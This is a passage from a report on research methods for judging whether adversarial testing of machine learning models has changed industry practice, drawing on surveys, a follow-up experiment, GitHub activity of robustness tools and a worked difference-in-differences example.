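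Some changes in the answers are hard to explain with confidence. The share of respondents who wanted tools for understanding the side effects of a fix fell from 71% to 11%. Oldfield suggests that such tools may have become available or that practitioners may have had bigger worries by then. With so few respondents, the fall might also reflect who happened to answer.

Some practitioners declined the project's first survey because their employers might disapprove, but were willing to answer a second one about perceptions of AI, which included some of the same questions. Of the second survey's respondents who worked on AI products, 84% said they considered fairness during development, compared with 50% in the first survey. Since two surveys in the same project differed by 34 points, a similar difference between 2019 and 2022 would not have to mean that practice had changed.

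Oldfield's respondents also said when they had started to prioritise fairness. About 40% had just begun, another 10% had started within the previous six months, and only 15% had started more than five years before. Asking this gives some evidence of change from a single survey, if people remember the date correctly. Researchers could also ask when a team first attacked one of its own models.

### Following up after an experiment

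An experiment can help show what caused a change. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) gave one group of practitioners "sticky" stories, meant to be memorable, about the harm an AI system could do. A comparison group read ordinary stories. It later asked both groups what they had done since.

People who had read the sticky stories reported more action, including discussions with colleagues about fairness and reducing harm. In the comparison group, one person vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, and another had plans but had not yet acted on them. But only nine people answered the follow-up, six from the sticky-story group and three from the other, and people who had done something may have been more likely to reply. The design is good for studying change, but this example is too small to establish much, and it relies on people's own reports of what they did.

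### What public code adds

Public code provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Many developers publish their software on GitHub, a website that records every change to the code. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 tools for testing how well models withstand attacks and other difficult inputs. They counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining tool had archived it, which makes it read-only.

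The new stars that some of the best-known tools received each year show how interest moved:

| Tool | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 614 | 769 | 843 | 837 | Active |
| CleverHans | 972 | 540 | 360 | 221 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 501 | 367 | 233 | 151 | Inactive |
| TextAttack | 0 | 622 | 449 | 332 | Inactive |
| PromptBench | 0 | 0 | 1,386 | 319 | Archived |

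Together, the 28 tools gained about 5,400 GitHub stars in 2021 and 2,800 in 2025. A star only shows that someone was interested enough to click, so fewer stars do not necessarily mean that fewer people now attack their models. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that star counts do not directly measure how many people use a tool or whether companies have adopted it. A bank could run Foolbox every night on its own computers without leaving a trace on GitHub. The list also omits PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming software, so a team that moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots with PyRIT would appear to have lost interest.

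Star totals can be even more misleading than yearly figures. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) reports that SHAP and LIME had the most stars among ten explanation methods and that their totals were rising, which it treats as a sign of use. But a total counts every star that hasn't been removed, so it can keep rising while interest declines. CleverHans had reached 6,402 stars by January 2026, although it gained 77% fewer in 2025 than in 2019.

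The maintenance figures are more useful because they relate to whether a tool will keep working. Attack software depends on other machine learning software that changes often. Owotogbe and colleagues estimate that half of the tools will have gone 180 days without a change by the time they are about three years and five months old. Universities produced 22 of the 28 tools, and work on a research tool may stop when the funding ends or the paper comes out. An inactive tool can still work well, but a company that relies on one for its release tests may have to maintain it itself.

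Like attack tools, most public fairness projects are not actively maintained. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) found that 20 of 62 (32%) were active, compared with 18% of the robustness tools. The real difference may be smaller, because the fairness study used a broader definition of activity that included, for example, resolving a reported problem.

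Counting the public projects that load SHAP or Foolbox each year would come closer to measuring use than interviews and surveys do. But it would leave out private code, including most of what banks and hospitals run, and code that loads a tool doesn't show whether anyone looked at the results. Repository counts are therefore best used to check what people report. If many practitioners said they had started attacking their models while downloads of every attack tool were falling, researchers would need to explain the difference.

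### What would show that attacks changed practice?

The answer depends on how large a change someone claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An attack changed one model | A dated record that connects the attack to a failure, the failure to a bug and the bug to a correction |
| Attacks changed a team's routine | Test logs with no attacks before a certain date and regular attacks over several later releases |
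| The new routine made models better | A comparison with similar teams that did not start attacking their models |
| Practice changed across an industry | The same questions, put to comparable random samples several years apart |

The company that measured how far its engineers had to alter violent pictures to get them past its filter might be able to support the first claim from its records. These might show that the pictures needing the least alteration were dark, that the training data contained few night scenes, and that the team added some. The team would then need to test the new filter on night scenes it had not used before. It should also retrain a copy of the old filter on the same number of ordinary pictures, because extra data can improve a model even if the diagnosis was wrong.

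A single repair doesn't show that a team has adopted a new routine. The team might attack a model once because a visiting researcher suggested it, then never do so again. Researchers could check logs from later releases to see whether the attacks continued, and examine the team's decisions to see whether the results mattered. A team that released every model regardless of the results would have added a test without changing how it developed models.

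A comparison is necessary because models may improve for other reasons. Suppose that a company has 20 teams and picks ten at random to start attacking their models this year, while the others wait until next year. Serious complaints per release fall from 12 to 7 in the first group and from 12 to 9 in the second. The estimated effect of the attacks is:

(12 − 7) − (12 − 9) = 2 fewer complaints per release

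Without the second group, the company would have attributed all five to the attacks. It would still need to check whether a difference of two was larger than the normal variation between teams.

Researchers can rarely see the records that these comparisons require. Deng and colleagues call for longer studies inside companies, including some where the researcher joins the organisation, but acknowledge that access is hard to get. Companies could help by publishing the dates of attacks, the number of failures found and the corrections that followed, without revealing how to repeat an attack.

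In studying a whole industry, choosing participants at random is harder than recruiting enough of them, because there is no complete list of machine learning practitioners. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% of practitioners to 15%, researchers would need about 140 randomly chosen people in each round, and the average survey in the review already had 201. Regulators can sample more easily because they know which firms they supervise. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority already survey British financial firms about every two years, and could ask each time whether a firm attacks its own models and what it last changed as a result.
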